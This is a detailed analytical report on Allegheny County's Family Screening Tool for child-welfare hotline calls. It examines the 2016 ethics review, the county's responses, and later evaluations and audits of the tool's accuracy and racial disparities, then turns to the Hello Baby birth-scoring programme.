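The published review is dated April 2017, eight months after the tool went live on 1 August 2016, but the county probably had it two to four months before launch. Dare and Gambrill cite nothing later than the developers' paper of 23 March 2016, write about the tool in the future tense, and describe as current a home-visit rule that the county replaced at launch. Hornby Zeller Associates, the consulting firm that evaluated the roll-out, also dates the ethical analysis to spring 2016 in its report, which appears in the department's 2019 edition of the package.

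The county's reply is harder to date. In it, officials describe staff training as finished and on-site support in "the early weeks" as still to come, which suggests they wrote it around the launch.

A review in spring 2016 was early enough, in principle, to stop the tool, but the county had already invited bids to evaluate it in December 2015 and picked the evaluators in early 2016, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). Nothing in the county's published account suggests that it had promised to follow a negative verdict. The review was not published until 2017, so families and critics could not read its conditions before staff began using the scores.

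### Comparing the tool with existing decisions

The review relies mainly on comparing the model's mistakes with those that staff already make, as Dare had done in New Zealand. Dare and Gambrill say that predictive models make fewer errors than checklists or even very good professionals, and are more transparent because anyone assessing them can measure the errors. They find it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument" against using the most accurate instrument.

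It is right to compare the tool with the old system, but the comparison requires evidence about both, and Dare and Gambrill cite little. All six of their references are to their own work or the developers'. The county's evidence against the old system, given on an older version of its web page, was that staff had screened out 27 percent of the highest-risk cases and screened in 48 percent of the lowest-risk ones. These figures rely on the model's own risk scores, though later outcomes lend the scores some support, since only 1 percent of the lowest-risk referrals that staff investigated led to removal within two years. The developers' table puts the share of low-risk referrals screened in at 24 percent, half the county's figure, probably because they defined the low-risk group differently.

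The developers also compared their model with Structured Decision Making, a widely used tool for which staff enter the answers. In Allegheny, the group with the highest scores was 23 times as likely to enter care as the group with the lowest. The ratio for Structured Decision Making was 9, but it came from California families followed for 18 months, compared with two years in Allegheny, so differences in place and follow-up period may explain part of the gap. The original accuracy figure for this first version of the Allegheny model, about 76 percent of pairs ranked correctly, was inflated, and the county later corrected it to 70 percent.

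The evidence on deaths is more mixed than the county's publicity suggested. *Using Predictive Modeling to Improve Child Welfare Decision Making in Allegheny County* (Culhane, 2017) cites a figure from the county official Erin Dalton that four in five children who died or nearly died from abuse had been reported but not screened in. The developers counted 21 children who had been referred more than 50 days before they died or nearly died. Staff had screened out 10 of them and screened in 11. The two counts may cover different years or different kinds of referral.

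The developers could calculate a removal score for 18 of those referrals. Half scored 15 or more, so at most half would have reached the mandatory threshold, a score of 18. The screeners had caught about the same share, but they were investigating nearly half of all referrals, while the mandatory rule covered only a quarter. With so few cases, the comparison favours the tool slightly at best.

The claim about the most accurate instrument is also too strong, and the county did not act on it. Including race made the model slightly more accurate, but it also raised Black children's share of the mandatory group from 2.66 to 3.76 times their share of the low-risk group. The developers recommended leaving race out, and the county agreed.

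The developers faced a similar choice in January 2017, when they tried a random forest, which combines many decision trees. They reported that it ranked 88 percent of pairs correctly, against 77 percent for the existing method, though the flaw that had inflated the earlier figures probably inflated these too. They hesitated to rely on it alone because nobody could explain to staff why one family scored higher than another. Intelligibility, like fairness, is an ethical reason to accept a less accurate model.

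Dare and Gambrill also overlooked an alternative in their own text. The county used "field screens", in which staff checked on a child before deciding whether to investigate. The developers had found that screeners were more inclined to screen out Black children when the rules required a field screen, but more inclined to screen in Black children than white ones without it. The reviewers cited this finding as an example of how modelling exposes hidden bias. They didn't ask whether more field screens, with or without a score, might have achieved some of what the tool was meant to do.

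### Why a phone call makes a difference

Dare and Gambrill think it is easier to justify scoring a family after a call than scoring every child at birth, for three reasons. First, a call gives some grounds for looking further into a particular family, and these may outweigh the usual presumption that people should consent to the use of their data. Second, fewer families have their records searched. Third, if screeners were already entitled to look at the records, the tool is a more effective way of doing what they were allowed to do. The distinction matters more here than in Dare's earlier review in New Zealand, where he conditionally approved a model that scored families nobody had reported.

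The first reason is sound but limited, because callers can be anonymous, mistaken or malicious, and a call is evidence about the child it concerns, while the tool draws on the records of everyone named. The second reason is plainly true.

The third is the weakest, and the reviewers themselves say it holds only to the extent that a diligent screener could, in principle, have found the same information. The county replied that the tool used no records its screeners couldn't already open. However, before the launch some screeners told Hornby Zeller that they searched the data warehouse for nearly every report, while others said they did so less than half the time. A typical search took 10 to 15 minutes. The tool routinely searched a family's past thoroughly and combined the results in a way no screener could by hand. A family could reasonably regard that as a greater intrusion even if the legal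 right of access stayed the same. A supporter could answer that the old system was arbitrary, since how closely officials looked at a family depended on which screener took the call.

The distinction became important later, when the county considered a score at birth. The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR) is an advocacy group that campaigns against needless removals. Its *Predictive analytics in Pittsburgh child welfare* (2018) called the distinction a "key caveat" in an otherwise favourable review.

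### Racial disparity and the promise of help

Black children in the county were almost three times as likely as white children to have contact with the child welfare system. Once referred, they were also more likely to be investigated and removed from their homes. Dare and Gambrill accept that a model trained on such records could reinforce the pattern, and compare it with predictive policing. If police stop young Black men more often, they will find more offences among them, and a model trained on the resulting arrests will lead police to stop them even more often.

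Dare and Gambrill argue that the hotline differs from predictive policing in what follows a high score. A police stop does nothing to prevent future stops, whereas a child protection visit is meant to find out whether the family is at risk and to deal with whatever problems it has. If the score overstates the risk, the visit should correct the error. They conclude that the tool escapes the objections that apply where the consequences are punitive.

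This step is important to the argument, and it depends on how families experience an investigation. The developers wrote that investigations have "potentially deleterious effects on families", and gave this as a reason to limit them. Parents cannot decline an investigation, and it can end with a child in care. Help is also less common than the argument implies. While the first version was in use, the county opened a case after about 39 percent of the investigations in which it had discretion, so it did not accept roughly six in ten of the investigated families for services. About 9 percent of these investigations led to the removal of at least one child within 90 days.

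A visit does not correct the original error either. The tool counts earlier reports whether or not investigators found anything, and Pennsylvania keeps unfounded reports on file for a year and 120 days. A family that neighbours or officials report too readily will therefore tend to score higher next time, even if each visit clears it. Dare and Gambrill also observe in a footnote that poverty does not seem to explain all of the difference in referral and removal rates. That weakens their more innocent explanation in the main text, that the disparities may reflect greater need.

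The argument has some merit because investigators do not see the score and can form their own view of the family, which should make the feedback weaker than it is in policing. A biased score does less harm when its consequences are milder, but it is still biased. The reviewers had good reason to say that disparity mattered less at the hotline than in policing, but less reason to say that the objection no longer applied.

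### The conditions and the county's answers

Dare and Gambrill approved the tool on several conditions. The table lists these conditions beside the answers in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017).

| What the reviewers asked for | What the county replied |
|---|---|
| Protocols for using information about people who are not the main concern of the call | Not a relevant concern, since the same staff could already see the same data |
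| Scores only for trained staff who need them | Only trained staff with a direct need would have access |
| Training on false positives and negatives, confirmation bias and stigma | Three hours of training before launch, with a written guide to follow |
| Room for professionals to use their judgement about high scores | The score should never override clinical judgement |
| Supportive responses that intrude as little as possible | Agreed that interventions aim to be protective |
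| Services that work, and staff trained to assess families | Shared the concern, but the immediate task was to choose the right children to investigate |
| Continuing monitoring of the tool, the training and the services | Two outside evaluations, weekly reports and a check of the model within a year |
| No use of the tool to cut or divert child protection resources | No answer |

The review most clearly influenced the training. The developers report that trainers used the ethical analysis to frame the discussion, with emphasis on confirmation bias and stigma. Any new tool would have needed some training, but these topics closely match the review's recommendations. Trainers described real referrals with the names removed, asked staff what they would decide, and then revealed the score. In a survey about six months after launch, all 18 screeners who responded said they were adequately prepared,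 and 94 percent said they understood what the score predicted. These self-assessments are weak evidence of whether screeners resisted confirmation bias. One employee told Hornby Zeller that the score is not connected to the current allegation and that this "needs to be said often because people forget".

The county and the developers had debated whether investigators should see the score, and they decided against it. This restriction fits the review, though the county says only that it was "consistent with" the reviewers' analysis. In April 2019 the county announced that it would explore wider uses, such as showing scores to the supervisors of investigations, because it thought too many high-risk cases were still going without services. Rittenhouse and colleagues wrote in 2026 that investigators still worked without the score. Sharing it with supervisors might not have broken Dare and Gambrill's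 condition as written, since a trained supervisor of investigations could easily claim to need the score. A tighter condition would have named the staff who could see it and required a new review before anyone else did.

The county's promise about clinical judgement was at odds with the mandatory rule from the start. Supervisors could override the rule, and they screened in only 61 percent of the "mandatory" referrals while the first version was in use. In 2019 the county treated this as a shortcoming and considered a "stronger approach" to make staff follow the score. It reasoned that many of the overridden referrals involved older children and allegations that did not sound like abuse, but that hospital records showed these children to be at higher risk of serious injury, including self-harm. That may be a good reason to offer those children help, but it is harder to reconcile with the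 county's statement to the reviewers that the score was only "an additional piece of information".

#### Monitoring that began before the review

The two outside evaluations were the county's most substantial safeguard. It hired Hornby Zeller to study how staff used the tool and Stanford University to study its effects, at a combined cost of about $405,000. The county had invited bids for the evaluations in December 2015, before the developers had written the papers that Dare and Gambrill reviewed, so the evaluations satisfy the recommendation but did not result from it. The county's Department of Human Services later published a summary of a second Stanford study, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023).

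The developers also carried out the promised check of the model in January 2017. They refitted it to newer data, found no improvement and kept the old weights. Day-to-day monitoring was weaker, and the county later admitted that its original quality checks were insufficient. For example, a change in how clinics recorded mental health diagnoses had made some of the model's variables differ from the data used to set its weights. Analysts had to find such problems by hand because the tool had no automatic warning.

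Another failure involved monitoring and staffing. In late 2017, with colleagues leaving or on medical leave and more calls coming in, screeners began sorting referrals into piles by apparent seriousness before running the tool. Some in the "not serious" pile turned out, a week or two later, to have high scores. Front-line managers had not reported the practice and the county had no system for detecting it. The county wrote that it was "lucky to catch the issue at all", then provided extra support and set up a way to track how long each referral took. Dare and Gambrill had warned that the tool would not deliver its benefits without adequate resources, and the county had not responded to that condition. However, their warning concerned deliberate cuts or reallocation, which did not happen here, so they only partly anticipated the problem.

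#### A changed rule on home visits

In its reply, the county presents a new field-screening policy as one of several design elements "conceived within the context of ethical consideration" and mentions the finding that field screens may reduce disparities. The old rule required a field screen before staff could screen out any referral involving a child aged six or younger. The new rule requires one for children aged three or younger who are affected by the allegations, for home-schooled children, and for a family's fourth referral in two years if nobody has investigated before. Staff may also order one whenever they want more information.

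For children aged four to six, this change departed from what the evidence in the review supported. The developers had linked smaller disparities to mandatory field screens, and the county made many of these screens optional. The county may have had good practical reasons, since field screens take time and the youngest children are at the greatest risk. But the change is poor evidence that the county followed the review. The first Stanford evaluation later found that screened-out children aged four to six had become slightly more likely to be referred again, and the county acknowledges that the new rule directly affected this age group.

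#### Relatives' data and consent

Dare and Gambrill disagreed most clearly with the county over the use of information about relatives and other people named on a call. They thought this use was defensible, for much the same reasons they gave about consent, but still wrote that "there should be protocols" for it. The county grouped the issue with consent and said it considered neither a relevant concern. It pointed out that it owned the data, that the tool gave nobody new access, and that its practice complied with federal health privacy law.

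Those points support the reviewers' argument that the use was permissible, but they don't address the request for rules on how staff should handle the information. If the county thought its existing data policies were enough, it could easily have set out which of them applied to, say, the treatment records of a grandmother who lives in the house. The county adopted the reviewers' reasons for approval without the safeguard that came with them.

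The review's overall conclusion similarly lost its conditions as others repeated it. The county singled out as most important the reviewers' remark that there would be "significant ethical issues" in *not* using the most accurate measure. By 2018, as NCCPR pointed out, a newspaper opinion piece was describing a decision not to use the tool as unethical.

### Were the reviewers independent?

The county called Dare and Gambrill "an independent team of ethicists" in its reply, and its current page on the tool still describes their analysis as independent. NCCPR disputed this in March 2018. It objected that Dare and Vaithianathan worked at the same university and had written papers together, and asked why the county could not find two scholars with no ties to the developers. It said the county had probably avoided Emily Keddell, a New Zealand critic of predictive modelling, because she would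 have been less favourable. It also called the nine-page review "startlingly superficial". NCCPR nonetheless praised the department's director, Marc Cherna, for keeping families together, and accepted that Dare might still be objective.

The charge that Dare and Vaithianathan were university colleagues is out of date. Vaithianathan was at the University of Auckland when *Vulnerable Children* (Vaithianathan, Maloney and colleagues, 2012) described the original New Zealand model, but the county's documents place her at Auckland University of Technology, a separate institution, when her team won the contract. NCCPR (2022) nevertheless repeated that Dare was a "faculty colleague" of one of the tool's creators. The critics are right about the joint work, which was more extensive than they spelled out. Hornby Zeller lists Dare as a co-author of the 2012 report, alongside four of the five people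 who wrote the Allegheny methodology report, and says the Allegheny tool builds on the concept in that earlier report.

In the methodology report, the developers name both Gambrill and Dare as members of the consortium that bid for and won the contract, a closer connection that NCCPR did not raise in its 2018 post. Elsewhere the county lists the team without them, so they may have had no part in building the model. But in their review, Gambrill and Dare refer to "the consortium of researchers led by Vaithianathan" without mentioning that they had belonged to it. The county's list of development costs includes $500,000 for Auckland University of Technology but no separate item for the ethics review, so it is unclear who paid for the review.

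This matters most for what the reviewers took on trust, especially the accuracy figures, and for questions they did not press, such as how the mandatory rule would work. An outsider would have had less reason to give the developers the benefit of the doubt. The reviewers' arguments could still be right, and readers can check most of them.

The county could reply that ethicists who join a project early can influence the design while it is still easy to change. The developers say that the two experts' guidelines shaped the tool's development, and they may have influenced the choice in 2015 to score calls instead of births. That is useful, but someone else should then have judged the result. The county did use outside evaluators later. It advertised the evaluation work and chose Stanford from seven proposals to study the tool's effects.

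## What later audits and evaluations found about the Allegheny tool

The county chose two Stanford researchers who had not helped build the tool, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince, to evaluate it, and paid for their work. They first reported in 2019. Since then, university researchers, a civil rights organisation and two of the tool's developers have studied the same screening decisions, mostly with data the county supplied. Some found that the tool flags Black families far more often than other families, and others found that racial gaps shrank after the county introduced it, but the two findings are compatible.

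### The Stanford evaluations

The county decided against a randomised trial, mainly for practical reasons, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince instead compared about 31,000 children referred between January 2015 and July 2016, before the launch, with about 34,000 referred between December 2016 and May 2018. They left out the first four months of use, when staff saw a score only if a child on the call already had a county record. Many newborns therefore had no score, even when their parents had long histories.

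An evaluation for the Allegheny County Department of Human Services counted an investigation as accurate if the investigator took further action, such as opening a case, or if someone reported the child again within 60 days. Further action is a reasonable measure because investigators do not see the score. A repeat report is a weaker measure because it may have little to do with serious maltreatment. The county stopped predicting repeat reports for much the same reason, according to the department's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024).

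By this measure, accuracy among investigated children rose from 42.9 to 46.6 percent. Nearly all of the gain was among white children, for whom accuracy rose from 39.3 to 46.4 percent, while the figure for Black children barely changed (47.3 to 47.5). After adjusting for changes in the families referred, the evaluators estimated that the county was correctly investigating about 24 more children a month. Accuracy jumped by about ten percentage points relative to the earlier trend when the county introduced the tool, but part of that gain faded as accuracy then fell by about half a point a month. Screened-out children were about as likely as before to go 60 days without a new report. The evaluators also found no sign that screeners had become more consistent with one another, although only 11 had handled enough calls to compare.

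Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince concluded that the tool had a "modest positive effect" on some outcomes, with no large or consistent differences by race. Allegheny County was more confident, writing in its summary that the tool "led to reductions in disparities" in case openings and making a similar claim in a press release, *Impact Evaluation on Allegheny Family Screening Tool Released* (2019). The evaluators had warned that nobody knows how much maltreatment occurs in each group, so a narrower gap in investigations could coincide with a wider gap in protection.

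NCCPR (2019) accepted that the tool had reduced a disparity but objected to how it did so. According to the evaluators' figures, the share of referred children whom the county investigated fell from 53.1 to 50.3 percent among Black children and from 43.7 to 42.9 percent among white children. These rates, combined with the accuracy figures, imply that about 17 of every 100 white children referred had an investigation that counted as accurate before the tool, and about 20 afterwards. For Black children the number fell from about 25 to 24. So roughly two-thirds of the narrowing came from acting on more white families. That is an improvement if the old system was overlooking white children in danger, but anyone who thinks the county already investigated too many families will see it as the wrong way to reduce the disparity.

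*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) examined the second version of the model by comparing about 20,000 children referred between October 2019 and March 2021 with children referred before the launch. The chance of an investigation rose by about two percentage points, mostly among families under the high-risk protocol. But the share of investigated children whom the county accepted for services fell by eight percentage points, even though their average risk score had risen. Better targeting should have raised that share. The evaluators suspected that other policy changes explained part of the fall, because acceptance also fell for abuse allegations, which the county investigates regardless of the score.

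Removals within 180 days of an investigated neglect referral fell by 2.7 points, compared with 1.5 points for abuse allegations. The tool and the policies around it may explain the difference of about one point. Racial gaps generally narrowed but did not close. The evaluators stressed that they could not fully separate the tool's effects from the effects of other changes or the pandemic, which overlapped with most of the later period.

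### When staff saw the wrong score

Some time after the launch, the county found that the live tool was miscalculating some scores. Database queries were wrongly returning zeros for some counts and yes-or-no items, so parts of a family's history could be left out of the calculation. Most of the scores that staff saw were still correct or nearly correct.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the error in the scores to test whether staff followed them blindly. All three researchers worked at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and they had foundation funding and help from county staff. Chouldechova had also written the 2018 case study of the tool with its developers. The team recalculated what the scores should have been and examined 11,802 referrals on which staff had seen a score and could choose whether to investigate.

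Staff did use the tool. They investigated about 45 percent of referrals both before and after its launch, but chose different ones. Among referrals that warranted a mandatory flag, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent. Staff also seemed to compensate for many scores that were too low. When the tool displayed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of the families whose correct score was higher, and about 30 percent of the others. After investigation, the county accepted for services more than half of the families whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the others.

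Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all referrals that the tool marked as mandatory, and 57 percent of those it marked by mistake. Some of the families marked by mistake probably had correct scores just below the threshold, so staff might have investigated many of them anyway.

Staff did not need to notice the error, because they had heard the call, could open the original records, where the missing history was still visible, and had learned the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool's launch would do as well. Their results are a good argument for letting staff disagree with the tool and count against the "stronger approach" to compliance that the county was considering in 2019. De-Arteaga and colleagues also praise the county for disclosing the error, which many organisations would have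 kept quiet.

### The tool on its own, and staff using it

In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues, mostly at Carnegie Mellon, published a paper on how child welfare workers reduce racial disparities in the tool's decisions. The researchers had received data from the county but had not helped build the tool. They compared the staff's decisions with those that would have resulted from using the tool alone.

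Shortly before the paper became public, county employees told the researchers that their analysis used the wrong files. The identification number in those files sometimes covered more than one child, and the researchers had excluded open cases differently from the county. The county sent a corrected dataset, and the team reran everything within two days. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) gives both sets of results.

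| | Original data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Children referred after the launch | 51,750 | 35,697 |
| Tool alone: Black and white children investigated | 71.0% and 51.0% | 67.9% and 50.0% |
| Staff using the tool: Black and white children investigated | 61.8% and 52.8% | 50.2% and 43.1% |
| Decisions that were accurate: tool alone, staff using the tool | 51.0%, 46.5% | 48.4%, 50.4% |

The main finding did not change. Staff using the tool produced a gap of 7.1 points between Black and white children, compared with the 17.9 points the tool alone would have produced. The result on accuracy reversed, and the researchers withdrew any claim about whether the tool or the staff were more accurate. They had always doubted that comparison because it scored staff on whether a removal follows, while staff try to judge whether a child needs an investigation now. They compared this to evaluating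 a player at a game "they are not actually playing".

County officials called the research "hypothetical" and pointed out that staff can always override the tool, according to *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* (Ho and Burke, 2022). The officials had a point, because the tool-alone figures match the share of children rated "high" or "mandatory", 58 percent of all those referred, and the county never had a rule of investigating everyone with a high rating. The mandatory flag alone covered 26 percent of children, but it still applied to 32.5 percent of Black children and 20.8 percent of white children, a gap of almost 12 points.

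Stapleton told Ho and Burke that the tool was "not decreasing the impact among Black families" and that the county's statements on accuracy and disparity were misleading. The corrected data partly support him. Before the launch, staff investigated 50.5 percent of Black children and 42.7 percent of white children, a gap of 7.8 points. With the tool, the gap was only 0.7 points smaller, and the share of Black children investigated had hardly changed.

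### Household scores and permanent records

The American Civil Liberties Union's auditors were openly critical of the child welfare system but had no ties to the developers. In 2021 the county gave them roughly the same records the developers had used for the second version of the model, along with the weights for several versions and three months of live data. The ACLU asked the county twice in early 2023 to comment on its findings and had received no reply when it published.

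The auditors examined the rule that gives a household the highest score of any child on the referral. When they scored children individually, similar proportions of Black and non-Black children received each score except 1 and 20. When they applied the household rule and the high-risk protocol, 33 percent of Black households counted as high risk, compared with 20 percent of non-Black households. Larger households are more likely to include a high-scoring child, but household size does not explain the whole gap, because Black households also scored higher than non-Black households of the same size.

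The developers had mostly reported the model's performance for individual children, but staff see one result per household. When the auditors measured performance by household, it often looked worse, with more false positives and wider racial differences. Someone could defend the single result because the county assesses every child on a referral and the child at greatest risk may not be the one the caller mentioned, but the developers could still have shown staff a score for each child.

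The auditors also examined variables that record whether a person has ever been in the county jail or on juvenile probation, however long ago and whatever the outcome. These "ever-in" variables cannot improve with time or good behaviour. Among Black households, 27 percent had a member with a juvenile probation record and 65 percent had a member with a jail record, compared with 9 and 40 percent of other households. The model also used three variables from public behavioural health services, such as whether the alleged perpetrator had any record there. The auditors found people who were identical on every other variable but whose scores differed by up to three points because of that record. Families who pay for private treatment are probably missing from this database.

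The auditors then retrained the model without these variables. The full model ranked 73.9 percent of pairs correctly. Without juvenile probation data, or without any of the "ever-in" variables, it ranked 73.7 percent correctly. So the county could have left out these records with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropping juvenile probation data would also have reduced by over 10 percent the share of affected families that the tool labelled high risk.

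Removing the "ever-in" variables would have done little to reduce the racial disparity. Among referrals with at least five people, the model without them still flagged Black households more often, by 15.6 percentage points instead of 17.4. Other variables carry much of the same information. The case for removing old criminal records therefore rests mainly on fairness to the people who have them, who cannot see or contest the score.

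### The Justice Department's questions about disability

*Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny*, an Associated Press article from January 2023, reported that federal civil rights lawyers were looking at the tool. Two unnamed sources said the lawyers had urged them to file complaints about possible discrimination against people with disabilities. Several complaints had arrived the previous autumn, including one from Robin Frank, a family lawyer in Pittsburgh, on behalf of a father with an intellectual disability who was trying to get his daughter back from foster care.

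The Americans with Disabilities Act prohibits discrimination based on disability. At various times the tool had used diagnoses such as schizophrenia and mood disorders, and records of Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit that many disabled people receive. The county said such data were "predictive of the outcomes" when it included them, and that parents with disabilities might need additional support. It also said it had sometimes removed disability data when updating the model. Traci LaLiberte, who studies disability and child welfare at the University of Minnesota, objected that such variables measure characteristics people cannot change rather than how they behave as parents.

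The county's defence is reasonable if a high score leads to support, but the score's immediate purpose is to help decide whether to open an investigation, which parents cannot refuse. The ACLU also found that a model without behavioural health records was about as accurate, which weakens the claim that those records were needed for prediction.

The department declined to comment, and the county said it had not heard from the department. The full scope of the department's interest was unknown. The complaints and the lawyers' conversations show that the department's lawyers took the question seriously, but not that they had found a violation. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe screeners as still using the tool in 2026, despite the scrutiny.

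### The developers' study of racial gaps

The most favourable findings come from a 2026 paper by Katherine Rittenhouse, an economist at the University of Texas, with Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan developed the tool, and they disclose that they still work with the county on other projects and have interests in a data consulting company. The paper appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and other researchers can ask the county for the data.

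Rittenhouse and colleagues examined 79,725 neglect referrals from 2010 to September 2019, counting a referral as Black if it involved at least one Black child. Before the tool launched, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black referral than a white one. The gap shrank by 3.3 points afterward. Some of the original gap could have reflected real differences in risk, so the researchers also compared referrals with the same score and similar allegations. Among these, staff had been 6.4 points more likely to investigate Black referrals, and this gap shrank by 3.1 points.

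The change was largest among referrals scoring 18 to 20, where the gap fell by 6.0 points, or 65 percent. Most of these referrals fall under the high-risk protocol, which makes investigation the default and seems to have left staff less room to treat similar families differently. In the full sample, the gap narrowed sharply in the first year and then partly reopened, but the reduction among the highest-risk referrals lasted.

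To study removals, the researchers used abuse allegations, which the tool should not affect, as a control group. If G is the removal rate for Black referrals minus the rate for white referrals, their estimate is

(G after − G before, for neglect) − (G after − G before, for abuse)

If racial gaps were shrinking across the agency for some other reason, the second bracket should capture that change and the subtraction should remove it. The gap in removals within three months fell by an estimated 1.7 points, or 48 percent of the earlier 3.5-point gap. This estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.9 points and a 95 percent confidence interval that runs from a fall of about 3.5 points to about no change. A simpler before-and-after comparison without the control group gave a similar and more precise estimate, a fall of 1.9 points, but it cannot rule out the effects of other changes at the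 agency.

Both types of error also became less common. The share of referrals that staff screened out but that were followed by a removal within six months fell from 1.50 to 1.17 percent for white referrals and from 3.02 to 2.70 percent for Black ones. The share that staff investigated without substantiating anything fell from 21.7 to 17.8 percent for white referrals and from 24.8 to 20.2 percent for Black ones. Among the highest-risk referrals, though, more investigations ended without a removal. The researchers conclude that the tool probably helped children of both races. That conclusion depends on their assumption that removals generally reflect serious maltreatment, which many critics reject.

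Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince reported in 2019 that the county made two other changes to screening when it launched the tool. It relaxed its rule requiring home visits before screening out referrals about young children, and it gave call screeners a larger role in recommendations. The researchers write that, to the best of their knowledge, the launch did not coincide with other changes to screening. Both changes affected neglect referrals but not the abuse allegations used as the control group, so comparing the two groups does not remove their effects. The home-visit change, at least, probably did not cause the improvement, since the developers had linked mandatory visits to smaller racial disparities.

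### Why the county said 73 percent

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' summary of recent research, *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, reports that the tool cut the racial gap in removals by 73 percent, from 4.3 to 1.2 points. This figure appears to come from an earlier version of the same study. It covers only investigated families, whereas the 48 percent in the published paper covers everyone referred.

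The two are linked, at least roughly:

removals per referral = investigations per referral × removals per investigation

Suppose 9 percent of investigations end in removal for both races, but staff investigate 50 percent of Black referrals and 43 percent of white ones. There is no racial gap among investigated families, but among all referrals, 4.5 percent of Black families and 3.9 percent of white families lose a child to foster care. Counting only investigated families hides any inequality in the decision about whom to investigate, which the tool is supposed to improve.

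The tool also changes which families are investigated. If staff start investigating more high-risk white families, removals per investigation rise for white families, and the gap shrinks even if just as many Black children enter care. The published figure avoids this problem and is the better one to cite, along with its wide margin of error, though it could partly reflect more removals of white children. The county's summary also reports that the tool cut the investigation gap for the highest-risk referrals by 83 percent, while the published paper reports 65 percent.

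### How an unequal tool can narrow a gap

The studies seem to conflict largely because they compare different things.

| Study | What it compares | Black–white gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 evaluation for the Allegheny County Department of Human Services | Investigations of children, before and with the tool | 9.4 before, 7.4 with the tool |
| Stapleton and colleagues | Investigations of children, by staff with the tool and by the tool alone | 7.1 for staff, 17.9 for the tool |
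| ACLU | Households under the high-risk protocol, in old data | 13 (Black and non-Black) |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Investigations of referrals, before and with the tool | 10.9 before, 3.3 lower with the tool |

A tool with a 13-point gap could reduce a smaller gap among staff. An example with invented numbers shows how, starting with 100 Black and 100 white referrals.

| | Black | White | Gap |
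|---|---|---|---|
| The tool rates as high risk | 33 | 20 | 13 |
| Staff investigate without the tool | 51 (25 high risk, 26 others) | 41 (13 high risk, 28 others) | 10 |
| Staff investigate with the tool | 50 (27 high risk, 23 others) | 43 (17 high risk, 26 others) | 7 |

Without the tool, staff investigate 76 percent of high-risk Black families and 65 percent of high-risk white families. The tool prompts them to investigate more than 80 percent of both groups, which adds more white families than Black ones, and they investigate fewer families outside the high-risk group. The overall racial gap in investigation rates falls, even though the tool's own ratings are more unequal than the staff's decisions were without it.

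The before-and-after studies are therefore the most relevant to a county deciding whether to adopt such a tool, and on balance they suggest that the gap narrowed modestly. Their estimates range from less than one point in the corrected Carnegie Mellon data to about three points in the developers' paper, depending on the years, the exclusions and whether researchers count children or referrals. If the county wanted staff to follow the score more closely, the tool-alone results would matter more, because they indicate which way the gap would probably move. Neither comparison shows whether it is fair for an old jail record to give a family a high score.

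None of these studies measured whether children suffered fewer injuries. Researchers did measure that in a randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado.

### What the ethics reviewers had foreseen

The later findings can be set against the review that Dare and Gambrill wrote in 2016.

| Later finding | Dare and Gambrill's review |
|---|---|
| The tool flags Black families more often | Named, but they thought the prospect of help largely answered the objection |
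| Staff judgement offset some wrong scores and reduced the tool's racial gap | Named: they asked for room to use professional judgement |
| People in the public databases may have no way to opt out | Named, as the ACLU acknowledges |
| Other household members' records can raise a family's score | Partly named: they asked for protocols on such information, and the county saw no need |
| The live tool miscalculated scores | Covered only by a general call for monitoring |
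| Using one score per household widens the racial gap | Missed |
| Health and disability data may be discriminatory | No condition addressed this |
| Some records count against a family forever, and families cannot see or contest the score | No condition addressed this |

The reviewers could have found the household problem before the launch. They knew the tool would produce one score per referral, and the developers already had the 2010 to 2014 records that the ACLU later used, so the reviewers needed only to ask for the results by household and race. They could not have found the score error in 2016, because it arose in the live system. But they could have required the county to recalculate a sample of live scores in the first weeks and compare them with the scores staff had seen, which is essentially how De-Arteaga and colleagues measured the error years later.

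## Hello Baby, 2019–2026: reviewing a score given at birth

Allegheny County's hotline tool scores a family only after someone has reported a concern about a child. In September 2020 the county launched Hello Baby, a voluntary programme for parents of newborns, and began scoring almost every family with a new baby. The same researchers led the work on both models. A high Hello Baby score leads to an offer of help instead of an investigation.

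The county's main reason was that the hotline misses many of the worst cases. In about half of the cases in which a child died or nearly died from abuse or neglect, nobody had made a referral beforehand. Erin Dalton, the department's director, points out in Allegheny County DHS's *Hello Baby Update* (2023) that even "absolutely perfect" decisions about referrals would not help those children. Existing prevention services did not make up for this. *Implementing the Hello Baby Prevention Program in Allegheny County* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and Benavides-Prado, 2020) reports that only 15 percent of children born in the county received any, and that most families in home-visiting programmes did not have high or complex needs. Child Welfare Monitor's post *Hello Baby*, written at the launch, welcomed the programme as an attempt to avoid the flaws of earlier prevention programmes.

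### Three tiers of help

The model sorts families into three tiers. The removal figures below come from the developers' test data, which covered 13,155 births between 2012 and 2015.

| Tier | Share of births | What the county offers | Removed by age three | Share of all removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 5% | A social worker and a family engagement specialist, with help on housing, child care and treatment | 20% | 54% |
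| Family Support | 24% | A visit from a neighbourhood Family Center | 3.2% | 43% |
| Universal | 71% | A website, a phone line and a texting service | Under 0.1% | 3% |

As with the hotline tool, the developers used LASSO to predict removal, this time before a child's third birthday. They narrowed 459 variables to 59. They also kept siblings together when they divided the records, which avoided the flaw that had inflated the first hotline model's results. The new model ranked 92 percent of pairs correctly, far more than the hotline tool, probably partly because most newborns' families have no history of trouble and are easy to tell apart from those with a long one.

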